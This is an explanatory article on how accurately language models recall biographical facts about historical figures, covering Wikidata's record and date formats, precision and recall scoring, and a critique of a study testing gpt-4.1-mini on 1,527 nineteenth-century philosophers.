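# How accurately language models recall the lives of historical figures, tested against Wikidata

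## What a Wikidata record of a person holds and how a model is tested against it

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and picks up a good deal of information about people in the process. If you ask one when Friedrich Nietzsche was born, it will normally give a date from what it learned in training, without consulting a search engine or documents. Researchers call this closed-book recall. Measuring it takes a long list of people and, for each of them, answers that a computer can compare. Wikidata, a free database that volunteers edit and that the Wikimedia Foundation hosts alongside Wikipedia, can supply both. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, put its size at 113 million entries and 1.62 billion statements. About one entry in ten describes a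 person.

A mismatch between a model's answer and Wikidata can be the model's error, the database's error or an artefact of the comparison. Scores therefore depend on the state of the record and the comparison method as well as the model's memory, and they are hard to interpret without knowing what a record looks like.

### Nietzsche's item

Wikidata gives each person or thing its own page, called an item, and a number that begins with Q. Nietzsche's is Q9358. The number distinguishes items that have the same name. According to the *Glossary* for Wikibase, the software that runs Wikidata, an item has exactly one label, or main name, in each language, but two items may share the same label. A short description and a list of aliases (other names and spellings) also help to tell them apart. Other databases can use the number as a common key. For example, the entry on Nietzsche at CWRC, a Canadian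 archive of research on writers, has the same birth and death dates as Wikidata and a link to Q9358. An item also has sitelinks, which are links to Wikipedia's language editions and other Wikimedia sites. Researchers often use the count of sitelinks as a rough measure of fame.

Wikidata records facts as statements. In the format that Wikibase's *JSON* defines, a statement joins a property, which is a field with a number beginning with P, to a value. Editors can add qualifiers, which give context such as the years in which a citizenship held, and references, which name the source. They can also enter "unknown value" or "no value", both of which differ from a missing statement. "Unknown value" under date of death means that the person died on a date nobody knows, while an empty field may only mean that no editor has filled it in.

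Tests on historical people keep returning to seven properties. EntityFacts' *Friedrich Nietzsche*, a display of Wikidata's content, has these values for six of them:

| Property | Number | Values for Nietzsche |
|---|---|---|
| date of birth | P569 | 15 October 1844 |
| date of death | P570 | 25 August 1900 |
| place of birth | P19 | Röcken |
| country of citizenship | P27 | Kingdom of Prussia; Germany |
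| occupation | P106 | writer; composer; philosopher; poet; pedagogue; playwright; music critic; classical philologist |
| field of work | P101 | philosophy; classical philology |

The seventh property is *influenced by* (P737), whose values are usually the items of other people. It goes on the item of the person who was influenced, so Nietzsche's influence on Heidegger belongs on Heidegger's item. A model that names Heidegger when asked who influenced Nietzsche has reversed the relation.

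Dates and birthplaces ought to have one correct value each. The lower rows are lists, and what they include is somewhat arbitrary. Few people asked for Nietzsche's occupation would think of "music critic", and a model asked for his nationality will probably answer "German", which may or may not count as a match for the Kingdom of Prussia. Items for less famous people often contain less information. EntityFacts' *Johann Eduard Erdmann* lists two citizenships for the nineteenth-century philosopher (Q64623), the Kingdom of Prussia and the Russian Empire, and includes "philosopher" among his occupations, but gives no field of work.

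When sources disagree, editors can keep the conflicting values and rank them. According to Wikidata's *Help:Ranking*, the default rank is "normal", and editors may mark a value as "preferred" or "deprecated". For example, an entry on Wikimedia Phabricator, the bug tracker for Wikimedia's software, describes three birth dates on the item for the emperor Vespasian (Q1419), including a preferred date of 17 November AD 9 and a deprecated date of 18 November.

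A tester who downloads the data may never see the disagreement. Wikibase offers a simplified export of "truthy" statements, which contains only a property's preferred values if it has any, and otherwise all its normal ones. The export also omits qualifiers, so Nietzsche's two countries appear without any years an editor attached to them.

### What happens to a date

A date in Wikidata has a timestamp, a precision code and a calendar. The code is 11 for a date exact to the day, 10 for the month, 9 for the year, 8 for the decade and 7 for the century. Nietzsche's birth date is +1844-10-15T00:00:00Z with code 11. If a date has only a year, such as 1952, the month and day can be zeros, as in +1952-00-00T00:00:00Z with code 9. Some entries have 01-01 in place of the zeros, with the same code and meaning. An example on Wikimedia Phabricator is an item with two birth dates in 1874 that differ only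 in this way.

Only the precision code distinguishes "some time in 1874" from 1 January 1874, and the most convenient export drops it. Wikidata distributes its data in two main formats. JSON stays close to what editors entered. RDF, a format built from subject–property–value triples, feeds the public query service and gives each date a simple value and a full value. Only the full value includes the precision code. In the simple value, a date known only to the year becomes 1 January of that year. The error can be larger for less precise dates. The user D063520 reported a person whose date of birth was recorded as "20th century" but exported as 1 January 2000.

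If a record has only the year 1874 and the export gives 1 January 1874, a strict comparison marks a model's answer of 12 May 1874 wrong, although nothing in the record contradicts it. A model that answered 1 January 1874 would get full marks for a day that nobody recorded. Checking the precision code prevents most of these errors. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026), for instance, grades answers no more finely than the recorded precision. But some dates known only to the year were entered with a precision code for the day. Wikidata's *Help:Dates* gives a February 2022 count of 23,879 birth dates on 1 January, against 10,999 on 2 January and 10,972 on 3 January. Part of the surplus comes from official registers that put down 1 January when the real day was unknown, and part comes from conversions between databases.

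Calendars cause a less obvious problem. The Gregorian calendar began to replace the Julian in 1582, and the last countries switched only in the 1920s. Wikidata supports both, and when an editor enters a date, the software treats it as Julian up to 1582 and Gregorian from 1583 unless the editor changes the setting. Wikidata's JSON keeps the date as entered, while its RDF converts every date to the Gregorian calendar, even those from before that calendar existed. Copernicus's item gives his date of birth as 19 February 1473, but the query service returns 28 February. A user reported this as a bug in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wrong birthday in result list of SPARQL when person was born before* (2019), and a reply explained that the conversion was deliberate. The conversion may well be sensible for sorting events, but a memory test that uses the query service's dates will mark the day wrong when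 a model gives the date on Copernicus's own item.

Checking the full value does not solve this problem. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, a date of 22 June 1498 is exported as 1 July 1498 but keeps the label "Julian", so anyone who trusts the label and converts the date to Gregorian shifts it a second time. Wrong labels can also prevent the conversion. FactGrid, a database project for historians, points out that the main tool for mass imports had no Julian setting before February 2023 and marked every date as Gregorian. Bach's birthday, 21 March 1685, is a Julian date. The query service returns it as 31 March if it is labelled correctly, but if it is labelled Gregorian, it stays at 21 March, the date that reference works print and a model is likely to have learned.

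Dates for ancient figures can also be misread by a year, because Wikidata's JSON format has no year zero and its RDF format does. Julius Caesar died in 44 BCE, which is written -0044 in JSON and -0043 in RDF. The choice of calendar hardly matters for nineteenth-century Germans or French people, but it still matters for Russians of the same period.

### The steps of a test

In *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*, Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) turned Wikidata statements into 20,000 questions about people and many other subjects. Their work is a convenient guide to how such a test runs. They tested models from 2023, which newer ones have long since overtaken, but the procedure is less dated than the scores.

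Yuan and colleagues drew half of their subjects from the quarter with the most Wikipedia page views and half from the quarter with the fewest. They kept a fact only if its value also appeared in the subject's Wikipedia article, reasonably assuming that every model had trained on Wikipedia. This filter is fair to the models, but it probably makes the test easier than one using unfiltered Wikidata facts.

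The prompt is the text that the model receives, and small choices in its wording determine what counts as a good answer. Wikidata lists Norwalk, California, as the birthplace of the comics writer Dan Wickline. "Where was Dan Wickline born?" can be answered correctly with either "Norwalk" or "California", which differ in granularity, or level of detail. Yuan and colleagues therefore preferred to ask for the city and state. On a subset of 2,000 questions, including ten sample answers in the prompt, rather than none, raised GPT-4's share of exact matches from 58.6% to 65.9%. A prompt can also allow the model to abstain by leaving a blank or writing "I don't know".

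After the model answers, the tester has to work out which Wikidata item each answer refers to, a task called entity linking. If a model gives "Mill" as an influence, the name could refer to John Stuart Mill or his father James, and "Prussia" could refer to the kingdom, the duchy or the later province. Yuan and colleagues used a simpler method and accepted any alias listed on the correct answer's item.

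A matching rule determines whether an answer counts as the same as the reference value, meaning the value in the record. Yuan and colleagues put dates into a standard order of month, day and year and applied two rules to the same answers. One required an exact match with the reference value, and the other required only that the value appear somewhere in the reply. With no sample answers to copy, MPT-7B, a small open model, scored 3.45% under the exact rule and 30.35% under the looser one, because many of its replies gave the correct value within a long sentence.

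They also checked their own questions by hand, which too few testers do. They found that 201 of the 2,000 were ambiguous or lacked support in Wikipedia, and replaced them. They did not repair the larger set, so a perfect model would have scored about 90% on it. Even in this mixed collection, the models did well on properties related to countries and badly on dates.

### Scoring ten invented people

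Suppose a test asks for the field of work of ten people who do not exist. Each record has at most one value, and the model gives at most one answer.

| Person | Record | Model's answer | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ethics | ethics | true positive |
| B | logic | logic | true positive |
| C | theology | theology | true positive |
| D | aesthetics | aesthetics | true positive |
| E | law | history | false positive and false negative |
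| F | botany | blank | false negative |
| G | metaphysics | blank | false negative |
| H | blank | politics | false positive |
| I | blank | blank | true negative |
| J | blank | blank | true negative |

A true positive is an answer that matches a reference value, and a false positive is an answer that matches none. A false negative is a reference value that the model did not produce. A true negative is a case where both the record and the model's answer are blank. Person E counts as both a false positive and a false negative, because the model gave a value that the record lacks and missed the one it has.

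Precision is the share of the model's answers that match the reference values. The model gave six answers and four matched, so precision is 4/6, or 67%. Recall is the share of reference values that the model recovered, here 4/7, or 57%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 62%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high.

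Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the record and the answer agree, including those where both are blank. Four matches and two shared blanks make six people out of ten, or 60%. Adding up the four counts in the table gives eleven cases instead, because person E is counted twice, and accuracy falls to 6/11, or 55%. Studies do not all handle cases like E in the same way, so two accuracy figures may differ for that reason alone.

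If the model had guessed wrongly for F and G, its precision would have fallen from 67% to 50%, but its recall would have stayed at 57% and its accuracy at 60%. Recall and accuracy give no credit for leaving a question unanswered rather than getting it wrong. For person H, the answer "politics" may be true even though H's Wikidata item has no value to match it. It is safer to call such an answer an unmatched value than an error.

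Suppose the model is also asked who influenced each of the same ten people. Eight of the records have nothing under P737 (influenced by), and the model leaves the same eight blank. For one of the other two it names the wrong person, and for the last it gives no answer. Its accuracy is 80%, even though it has recovered no influences (precision is 0/1 and recall 0/2). A program that returned blanks for everybody would also score 80%. The sparser the property, the more these shared blanks raise accuracy, and influences and fields of work are sparse, unlike birth dates. Precision and recall both ignore shared blanks, so they are the figures to look for on such properties.

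### From gapped sentences to whole databases

Systematic testing of this kind goes back to 2019. Ghosh and colleagues credit Fabio Petroni and colleagues with the idea of treating a language model as a database, and with LAMA, a benchmark of roughly 50,000 facts. LAMA's facts came from database triples and existing question sets, rewritten as sentences with a gap for the model to fill, like "Friedrich Nietzsche was born in ___". Later researchers extended the approach to other languages and to subjects of varying popularity, and tests like that of Yuan and colleagues ask full questions instead. The designer still chose every fact in advance, so the tests didn't show what else the model would get right or wrong about a person.

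*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scores whatever facts a model includes in a biography. The researchers sampled 183 people from Wikidata who also had Wikipedia pages and asked each model for a biography of each person. Human annotators split the biographies into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked them against English Wikipedia. Wikidata supplied only the names. A biography's score is the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports, and a model's score is the average over its biographies, excluding refusals. ChatGPT scored 58.3% and the older InstructGPT 42.5%. PerplexityAI, which could search the web and so was not closed-book, scored 71.5%.

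This score measures precision but not recall, as Min and colleagues acknowledged, so a model can raise it by writing less or by declining the hard cases. ChatGPT declined to answer for 14.2% of the people and InstructGPT for 0.5%, so their averages cover different groups. Every atomic fact also has equal weight, so "He was a philosopher" counts as much as an exact date of death.

In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to build a whole database. They asked GPT-4.1, then among the strongest models, for all the triples it could give about the engineer Vannevar Bush. They then asked the same about each new name in the reply, and continued through ten layers. This took 18 days, cost $14,136 and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. Ghosh and colleagues counted about 1.2 million people among those entities. Only 43% of the subjects had a Wikidata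 item, so Hu, Nguyen and colleagues checked the triples with web searches instead. In a random sample of 1,000 triples, 75.5% were true, 5% plausible and 19.5% false. For triples about people, Ghosh and colleagues found that 74.2% were true and 19.3% false.

Even when GPTKB and Wikidata both cover a person, comparing them can count true answers as errors. GPTKB lists three fields for Friedrich Nietzsche (literature, philosophy and cultural criticism), while Wikidata lists philosophy and classical philology. Only philosophy matches, so the model scores a precision of 33% (one of three answers), a recall of 50% (one of two reference values) and an F1 of 40%, although its description of Nietzsche isn't false. GPTKB gives Johann Gottfried Herder three birthplaces, Mohrungen, East Prussia and the Kingdom of Prussia, which are one place at three levels of detail. If the reference record listed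 only the town, the other two would count as unmatched.

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) measured recall, which FActScore had left out. They prompted 20 models for all they knew about 10,000 subjects, then checked the replies against Wikipedia articles and up to 20 web documents per subject, and checked those sources against the replies. Restricting a model to a fixed list of fields, as Wikidata does, raised its precision but lowered its recall. A second language model acted as the judge and agreed with human raters about 80% of the time. It accepted only 91.5% of statements taken directly from the Wikipedia articles, so even a flawless model would probably score below 100%.

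## A test on 1,527 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850

FActScore and GPTKB used whatever facts the model generated about a person, and Yuan and colleagues mixed people with many other subjects. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) requested the same six fields for each of 1,532 philosophers in Wikidata who were born between 1800 and 1850: date of birth, date of death, place of birth, country of citizenship, influences and field of work. The group includes Nietzsche (born 1844) and Erdmann (born 1805), but also many people whom few historians of philosophy would recognize.

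The test on philosophers is the second of three in the study. In the first, the same model had to reproduce entries from the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*, and in the third it had to list the papers that cite 50 publications on COVID-19. Boudourides was looking for what he calls structural hallucination, meaning output that reads well sentence by sentence but gets the organisation of a subject wrong, such as who influenced whom. The ordinary scores for each field are more useful than this broader concept for judging how well a model recalls people's lives.

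### Twenty names per request

Boudourides ran the test closed-book on gpt-4.1-mini, OpenAI's smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4.1, the model that produced GPTKB. He sent the names in 77 requests of up to 20 names each, with a fixed prompt that asked for all six fields and allowed blanks. He set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, to 0. At that setting the model chooses the most probable word each time, so repeating the requests would give much the same answers.

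The prompt allowed blanks, so the model could have left a field empty instead of giving a wrong date. It had to cover 20 people and 120 fields in a single reply, and it wrote each record with the earlier ones in its context. Batching saves money, but with only one run there is no way to tell whether asking about one philosopher at a time would have produced better answers.

Boudourides matched replies to Wikidata records by exact name. This worked for 1,527 of the 1,532 people, and losing the other five can hardly affect the results. But if the model described someone else with the same name, its reply would still be paired with the philosopher's record, and the dates and places would be counted as wrong.

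A program then compared each answer with the reference value, accepting some dates that were slightly off. Boudourides counted an answer that didn't match as a hallucination only if it was also missing from DBpedia, another free database. DBpedia is not a very independent check, because it takes its content from Wikipedia, largely from the boxes of facts beside the articles, and Wikidata's editors also copy from Wikipedia. The two databases can therefore share a mistake. DBpedia also usually has no entry for a philosopher without a Wikipedia article. An answer found in DBpedia is probably right, but one that isn't there may be wrong or may concern something DBpedia doesn't cover.

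The second check, against DBpedia, made very little difference. Subtracting the figures in the published table shows that it confirmed about 118 of some 5,000 answers that did not match Wikidata, or 2.3%. Just over half of those 118 were birthplaces. Boudourides kept only the totals, not the individual DBpedia responses, so nobody can now check whether DBpedia contradicted a particular answer, had an empty field or had no page for the person.

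### Results by field

| Field | Precision | Recall | F1 (95% interval) | Answers in neither database (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| date of birth | 0.258 | 0.183 | 0.214 (0.193–0.238) | 73.3% (70.6–75.8) |
| date of death | 0.262 | 0.185 | 0.217 (0.195–0.239) | 73.1% (70.4–75.7) |
| place of birth | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.136 (0.118–0.156) | 80.3% (77.9–82.5) |
| country of citizenship | 0.585 | 0.588 | 0.586 (0.560–0.612) | 40.4% (37.7–43.2) |
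| influences | 0.092 | 0.117 | 0.103 (0.072–0.138) | 89.6% (86.4–92.2) |
| field of work | 0.185 | 0.326 | 0.236 (0.216–0.257) | 80.3% (78.5–82.0) |

The dates of birth the model gave matched Wikidata about one time in four, and its birthplaces matched one time in seven. Only citizenship matched more than half the time.

Boudourides calculated the F1 intervals with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing a new set of records at random from the 1,527, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score each time. These intervals show how much the score might shift with a different sample of philosophers, but not with a different prompt, batch size or model. The intervals in the last column use the standard Wilson formula, which treats every answer as independent. That is fine for dates, but it probably makes the intervals for influences and fields of work a little too narrow, since several answers can concern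 the same person.

Citizenship scored clearly higher than any other field. Next come the two kinds of date and field of work, which are too close to rank, and then birthplaces and influences, which are also too close to rank. Boudourides explains this order by saying that the model does better on fields with few possible values, such as countries, and worse on "set-valued" fields that need specific recall, such as influences and birthplaces. The first part of this explanation is plausible, but the second fits the results badly, because a birthplace is normally a single value, and field of work, which is a list, scored slightly higher than either date.

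The citizenship score may also overstate recall, because a name can suggest a person's nationality, though not their birthday. Someone who had never heard of Kuno Fischer would probably guess that he was German, and similar guesses about other philosophers would often be right. Boudourides did not include a baseline of guesses made from names alone, so it is impossible to say how much of the 0.586 reflects knowledge of the individual.

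The rates in the last column differ from those in the study's first version, from March 2026. That version reported "hallucination rates" of 98.8% for birth dates and 97.4% for citizenship, and its summary gave more than 93% across the biographical fields. It divided the number of unconfirmed misses by the number of misses instead of by the number of answers. For citizenship, the model gave 1,204 answers, of which 500 missed the Wikidata value, and DBpedia failed to confirm 487 of those 500, or 97.4%. The revised version, from November 2026, uses the same answers but divides 487 by all 1,204, which gives 40.4%.

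### How often the model left a field blank

Boudourides's table gives the number of answers in each field but not the number of blanks, though most of the missing figures can be calculated. Everyone in the sample has a recorded date of birth, because the sample was chosen by date of birth. The model gave 1,085 dates of birth for 1,527 people, so it left 442 blank. Its precision was 0.258, which means that 280 of the 1,085 dates matched and 805 did not.

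| Field | Answers given | Matched Wikidata | Confirmed by DBpedia only | People left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| date of birth | 1,085 | 280 | 10 | 442 (29%) |
| date of death | 1,076 | 282 | 7 | 451 (30%) |
| place of birth | 1,134 | 163 | 60 | 393 (26%) |
| country of citizenship | 1,204 | 704 | 13 | 323 (21%) |
| influences | 424 | 39 | 5 | at least 1,170 (77%) |
| field of work | 1,930 | about 357 | about 23 | at least 350 (23%) |

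The blank counts in the first four rows are correct only if the model never gave more than one answer per person. If it sometimes gave two citizenships, it left more people blank than the table shows. For influences and fields of work, where several answers per person are normal, the totals give only the minimum number of people left blank.

For dates of birth, the model matched the record for 18% of the philosophers, gave a date that did not match for 53%, and left 29% blank. It abstained far too seldom, since nearly three in four of the dates it gave did not match. The first four fields have similar numbers of blanks, perhaps because the model had no information on much the same few hundred people and skipped them each time, but this can't be confirmed from the totals.

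The dates of birth match for 280 of the 1,527 philosophers (18.3%), but the published accuracy is 0.120. Boudourides counts each wrong date twice, as with person E among the ten invented people, and so divides the 280 matches by 2,332 outcomes instead of 1,527 people.

With influences the same formula has the opposite effect. Accuracy is 0.641, the highest of any field, while F1 is 0.103, the lowest. The model named 424 influences, and 9.2% of them, or 39, matched. The other 385 are false positives. Recall of 0.117 implies that the records contain about 333 influences in all, of which the model missed about 294. If T is the number of people for whom both the record and the model's answer are blank, then

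accuracy = (39 + T) / (39 + 385 + 294 + T) = 0.641

and T comes to about 1,173, give or take a few for rounding. In other words, the high accuracy rests almost entirely on some 1,170 philosophers for whom Wikidata has no influences and the model offered none. Take them away and accuracy falls to 39 out of 718, or 5%. A program that left influences blank for everybody would have scored at least 78%, well above the model. Boudourides himself attributes the 0.641 to the empty fields.

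Blank records also affect the citizenship score, but here they lower it. The same arithmetic gives about 1,197 recorded citizenships, so at least 330 of the philosophers have none in the reference data. For about 115 people, neither the model nor the reference data gave a citizenship. That leaves at least 210 or so for whom the model named a country and the reference data listed none. These answers make up more than 40% of the 500 misses, and many of them may well be correct. Among philosophers with a recorded citizenship, at least 71% of the model's answers matched, compared with 58.5% overall.

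Leaving out people with no recorded birthplace makes little difference to the birthplace results. It removes about 165 of the 971 unmatched answers and raises precision only from 14% to about 17%, so most of the unmatched answers differed from a place that Wikidata does record. Some may differ only in how specific the place is, like the town and the kingdom that GPTKB gave for Herder, but the totals do not separate these from plain errors.

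Precision is also hard to interpret for field of work, because the model supplied 1,930 fields and the records contain only about 1,095. Even if it had named every recorded field, its precision could not have exceeded 57%. The model may have invented some of the extra fields, but many could be there because it described a philosopher's interests more fully than a Wikidata editor did. Boudourides also compared answers with reference values by meaning, using a small language model to turn text into vectors and measuring the angle between them. This should give partial credit for "moral philosophy" when the recorded field is "ethics". The scores varied widely between philosophers, and the measure is little use for influences, because two names can be close in meaning without either person having read the other.

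### Who influenced Fischer and Stumpf

Of the 424 influences the model named, 380 were in neither database. Boudourides describes the resulting networks as largely inconsistent with the documented record and as an example of structural distortion. He prints two cases in full, and both make the count of 380 look less bad for the model.

Kuno Fischer (1824–1907) was a German historian of philosophy. The model gave Hegel and Kant as his influences, and both counted as false positives because his Wikidata record listed none, though both are good answers historically. Fischer studied at Halle under Erdmann, a Hegelian, and was himself broadly a follower of Hegel, especially early in his career. His 1860 book on Kant's life and the foundations of Kant's doctrine helped to start the "return to Kant" in German philosophy, and he later argued at length with Adolf Trendelenburg, a philosopher in Berlin,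 over how to interpret Kant. His large history of modern philosophy has volumes on both Hegel and Kant.

The second case is Carl Stumpf (1848–1936), who founded the Institute of Psychology in Berlin and supervised Edmund Husserl. His Wikidata record listed one influence, the Bohemian philosopher and mathematician Bernard Bolzano, but the model named Franz Brentano instead. This counted as two errors, one for naming Brentano and one for omitting Bolzano.

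Brentano is almost certainly the better answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Stumpf*, Stumpf's two main philosophical inspirations were Brentano and Hermann Lotze. Stumpf was studying aesthetics and law at Würzburg when he met Brentano in July 1866, at the public disputation for Brentano's habilitation (the qualification for teaching at a German university). He then decided to study philosophy with him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Franz Brentano (1838-1917)* also lists Stumpf among the students Brentano influenced extensively.

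Historians disagree about the relative influence of Brentano and Lotze on Stumpf. In *Carl Stumpf’s Debt to Hermann Lotze*, Milkov sets out to "free Stumpf from Brentano" and to show how much he took from Lotze, who supervised both his doctorate and his habilitation. But Milkov also quotes Stumpf's 1919 statement that his basic doctrines in logic, psychology, ethics and metaphysics were Brentano's. Other scholars have treated Stumpf as an orthodox follower of Brentano. According to a later revision of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the truth lies somewhere in the middle. Brentano belongs on the list under all of these views.

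Bolzano died in the year Stumpf was born, so any influence must have come through his writings or through other people. But their ideas are connected. Stumpf held that a judgment has a content, which he called a state of affairs, distinct from the act of judging. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry compares this with Bolzano's "proposition in itself", though Stumpf's states of affairs depend on acts of judgment, while Bolzano's propositions exist whether or not anybody thinks them. An editor could defend listing Bolzano as one influence among several. Listing him alone, however, gives an odd picture of Stumpf, and a test that treats him as the complete answer will penalise a model for giving the standard account.

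All three unmatched names in the printed cases are historically sound. They are weak evidence about the other 382, because Boudourides chose the two examples and both men are well documented. For most of the sample, nobody has checked the unmatched influences by hand, and it is unlikely that nearly all of them are true. Boudourides notes that the examples cannot settle whether an unmatched answer is extra knowledge, a falsehood or a gap in the reference record. He still labels these answers "hallucination", which is less careful because it implies that they are false.

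A model can also give a true answer without recalling anything about the philosopher. It could name Kant or Hegel as an influence on hundreds of nineteenth-century German philosophers, and the answer would usually be defensible. Naming Brentano as an influence on Stumpf is more specific, so it is better evidence that the model had learned something about Stumpf himself. A historian who checked a sample of the 385 misses would need to ask whether each influence is real and whether the model would have named it for anybody.

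### Approximation or retrieval

Boudourides interprets the date scores as "consistent with generative approximation rather than factual retrieval". This would mean that the model generates a plausible date of death for a philosopher of that period instead of retrieving a stored one. He finds the result for dates of death particularly striking, because each person has only one correct answer and DBpedia confirmed just seven of the 794 dates that did not match Wikidata.

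There is good evidence for approximation in a large part of the sample. For about 800 people, the model gave a date of birth that did not match Wikidata, though it could have left the field blank. Its dates were complete enough to look like knowledge. For example, Kuno Fischer was born on 23 July 1824, but the model gave 22 April 1824. Kant's birthday is 22 April, and 1824 was the centenary of his birth. This may be a coincidence, but a model that had learned Fischer's birth year and a great deal of text linking him to Kant might fill in the day and month from Kant's birthday.

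Approximation explains only part of the sample, though, because the model evidently retrieved some philosophers' dates and made up others. When Boudourides rescored the dates and accepted only exact matches, F1 for dates of birth fell from 0.214 to 0.150, a score that corresponds to correct dates for about 196 people. The years from 1800 to 1850 contain more than 18,600 days, so a model that guessed dates within that period would be very lucky to get even one exact match in 1,085 attempts. Even if some of the matches are years that the export turned into 1 January, most must be dates the model had learned, such as Stumpf's 21 April 1848. The scores combine retrieved and made-up dates, and give a household name such as Nietzsche the same weight as someone with a two-line record.

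Boudourides never reports how often the year alone was right. Fischer's answer has the correct year but counts as a complete miss, just as it would if the model had put his birth in 1803. A model that could only place a philosopher in the early or middle nineteenth century would get the year of birth right about 2% of the time. If the model got the year right for most of the 805 misses, its main weakness would be days and months, and its recall would be good enough for many historical purposes. The F1 of 0.214 is compatible with either case. The study's reproducibility package includes the item-level comparison with Wikidata, so somebody could count the correct years without querying the model again.

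The model's approximation is easier to see in the thesaurus test. Roget's entry for "Dextrality" concerns the right hand and the right side, with words such as "starboard" and "dexter". The model filled it with words for skill, such as "adroitness" and "nimble", and matched none of Roget's. Across the 30 sampled entries, it recovered none of the 262 words that the 1911 edition marks as obsolete, against 10.8% of the rest. The model replaced old vocabulary with current vocabulary. Boudourides warns that these results describe the output and do not identify a mechanism, because he did not vary the training data. The same warning applies to the philosophers, for whom the pooled scores don't even show whether the wrong dates are too late, too early, or clustered around those of better-known contemporaries.

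The choice of model also limits the conclusion. A small model can store fewer details of little-known lives than a large one, and gpt-4.1-mini was already old when Boudourides revised the study in November 2026. Stronger models do considerably better on questions of this kind. Because the study used one prompt and one run, it is also unclear how much of the failure comes from asking for 20 people at once. Boudourides regenerated the item-level comparison with Wikidata from the saved answers and reproduced every total exactly, so the low scores do not come from an arithmetic error. But whether each miss is a failure of memory depends on the rule that matched the answers to the records.

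## How matching rules create and hide errors

Boudourides compared answers and records as text. His program puts both values into lower case, trims stray spaces and accepts them as a match if either contains the other, so "Kant" matches "Immanuel Kant". If neither contains the other, the program splits each value into tokens at spaces, hyphens and commas, and drops any repeats. It then calculates

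overlap = number of shared tokens / number of tokens in the larger set

and accepts the pair if the overlap is at least 0.6. The same rule covers dates, places, countries, names and fields of work.

Because the rule is simple, anyone can rerun it and get the same result. Boudourides chose it partly to prevent an unreported similarity model from counting different values as matches. It also handles small variations in names, since "John S. Mill" and "John Stuart Mill" share two of their three tokens. It is much less suited to dates, because the meaning of each number in a date depends on its position, and a set of tokens has no order.

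### Fischer's birthday and four constructed dates

Kuno Fischer's recorded date of birth, 1824-07-23, becomes the set {1824, 07, 23}, and the model's wrong answer becomes {1824, 04, 22}. The sets share only the year, so the overlap is one third and the answer fails. The table adds four constructed pairs.

| Model's answer | Record | Overlap | Match at 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1824-04-22 | 1824-07-23 (Fischer) | 1/3 | no |
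| 1825-07-23 | 1824-07-23 | 2/3 | yes |
| 1824-07-04 | 1824-04-07 | 3/3 | yes |
| 1824-05-12 | 1824-01-01 (only the year is known) | 1/3 | no |
| 1831-01-01 | 1824-01-01 (only the year is known) | 1/2 | no, but yes at 0.5 |

An answer with the wrong birth year passes if the day and month are right, no matter how far off the year is, so 23 July 1925 would also match. Swapping the day and the month, a common slip between American and European formats, doesn't change the set of tokens, so 4 July matches 7 April at every threshold.

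The answer of 12 May 1824 fails for a different reason. Suppose it is correct, and the record says 1 January only because a bare year was exported as a full date. The repeated "01" collapses into one token, so the record becomes {1824, 01}. The answer shares only one token out of three with it, which fails at every threshold Boudourides reported (0.4 to 1.0). At 0.6, a correct full date passes against such a record only if the birthday is in January or on the first of another month, which covers 42 days of the year, or about one birthday in nine. The rule therefore usually penalises a model for giving a more precise date than Wikidata has, while a bare "1824" always passes because the record contains it.

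### Why a looser threshold raised the score

Boudourides rescored all six fields at thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0. For dates of birth, F1 was 0.306 at 0.4 and 0.5, 0.214 at 0.6, and 0.150 from 0.7 upwards. F1 falls in steps because two full dates can overlap only by 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Each drop therefore comes from pairs with the same overlap, and the published scores are enough to estimate how many such pairs there were.

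F1 equals twice the number of matches divided by the sum of the number of answers and the number of reference values. For dates of birth, that sum is 1,085 + 1,527 = 2,612, so an F1 of 0.306 corresponds to about 400 matches, 0.214 to 280 and 0.150 to 196. The same calculation works for dates of death.

| Overlap | Dates of birth | Dates of death | What such a pair looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or one value contains the other | about 196 | about 174 | the same date, or day and month swapped |
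| 2/3 | about 84 | about 108 | one of the three parts is wrong, possibly the year |
| 1/2 | about 120 | about 103 | 1 January in two different years |
| 1/3 or less | about 685 | about 691 | Fischer's date, or a full date against a bare year |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 adds 120 pairs, and nearly all of them must be two dates of 1 January in different years, like 1824 and 1831 in the constructed example. An overlap of exactly one half requires two sets of two tokens each, and a full date has only two tokens when its day and month are the same number, as in 1 January or 4 April. Real birthdays rarely fall on those twelve days, so the answer and the record are unlikely to both fall on one by chance. If the years also matched, the overlap would be 1.

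This is an inference from the published table, and Boudourides does not report it. A plausible alternative is that the model wrote zeros for the month and day, since an answer such as 1824-00-00 also overlaps by one half with 1824-01-01. In that case the year would be right. But the prompt asked for a full date, and the same model tended to fill gaps with 1 January. When Boudourides asked it for the publication dates of papers on COVID-19, it usually gave 1 January of the publication year. Under either explanation, the sample contains at least 120 or so records that are almost certainly dated 1 January. Only about four of 1,527 real birthdays should fall on that date, so most of these records must represent years without a known day.

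The looser rule raised F1 by almost half by accepting the model's answers about another 120 philosophers. The model probably had the year wrong for almost all of them, and the year was all that Wikidata had. The looser threshold hides those errors, so the higher F1 doesn't show that the answers were nearly right.

Boudourides warns that date scores depend on the matching threshold, and explains that a threshold of 0.6 accepts dates with the right year and month but the wrong day. That threshold also accepts other kinds of mismatch. Even his strictest setting, which he calls exact matching, accepts dates with the day and month swapped and dates that give only the year.

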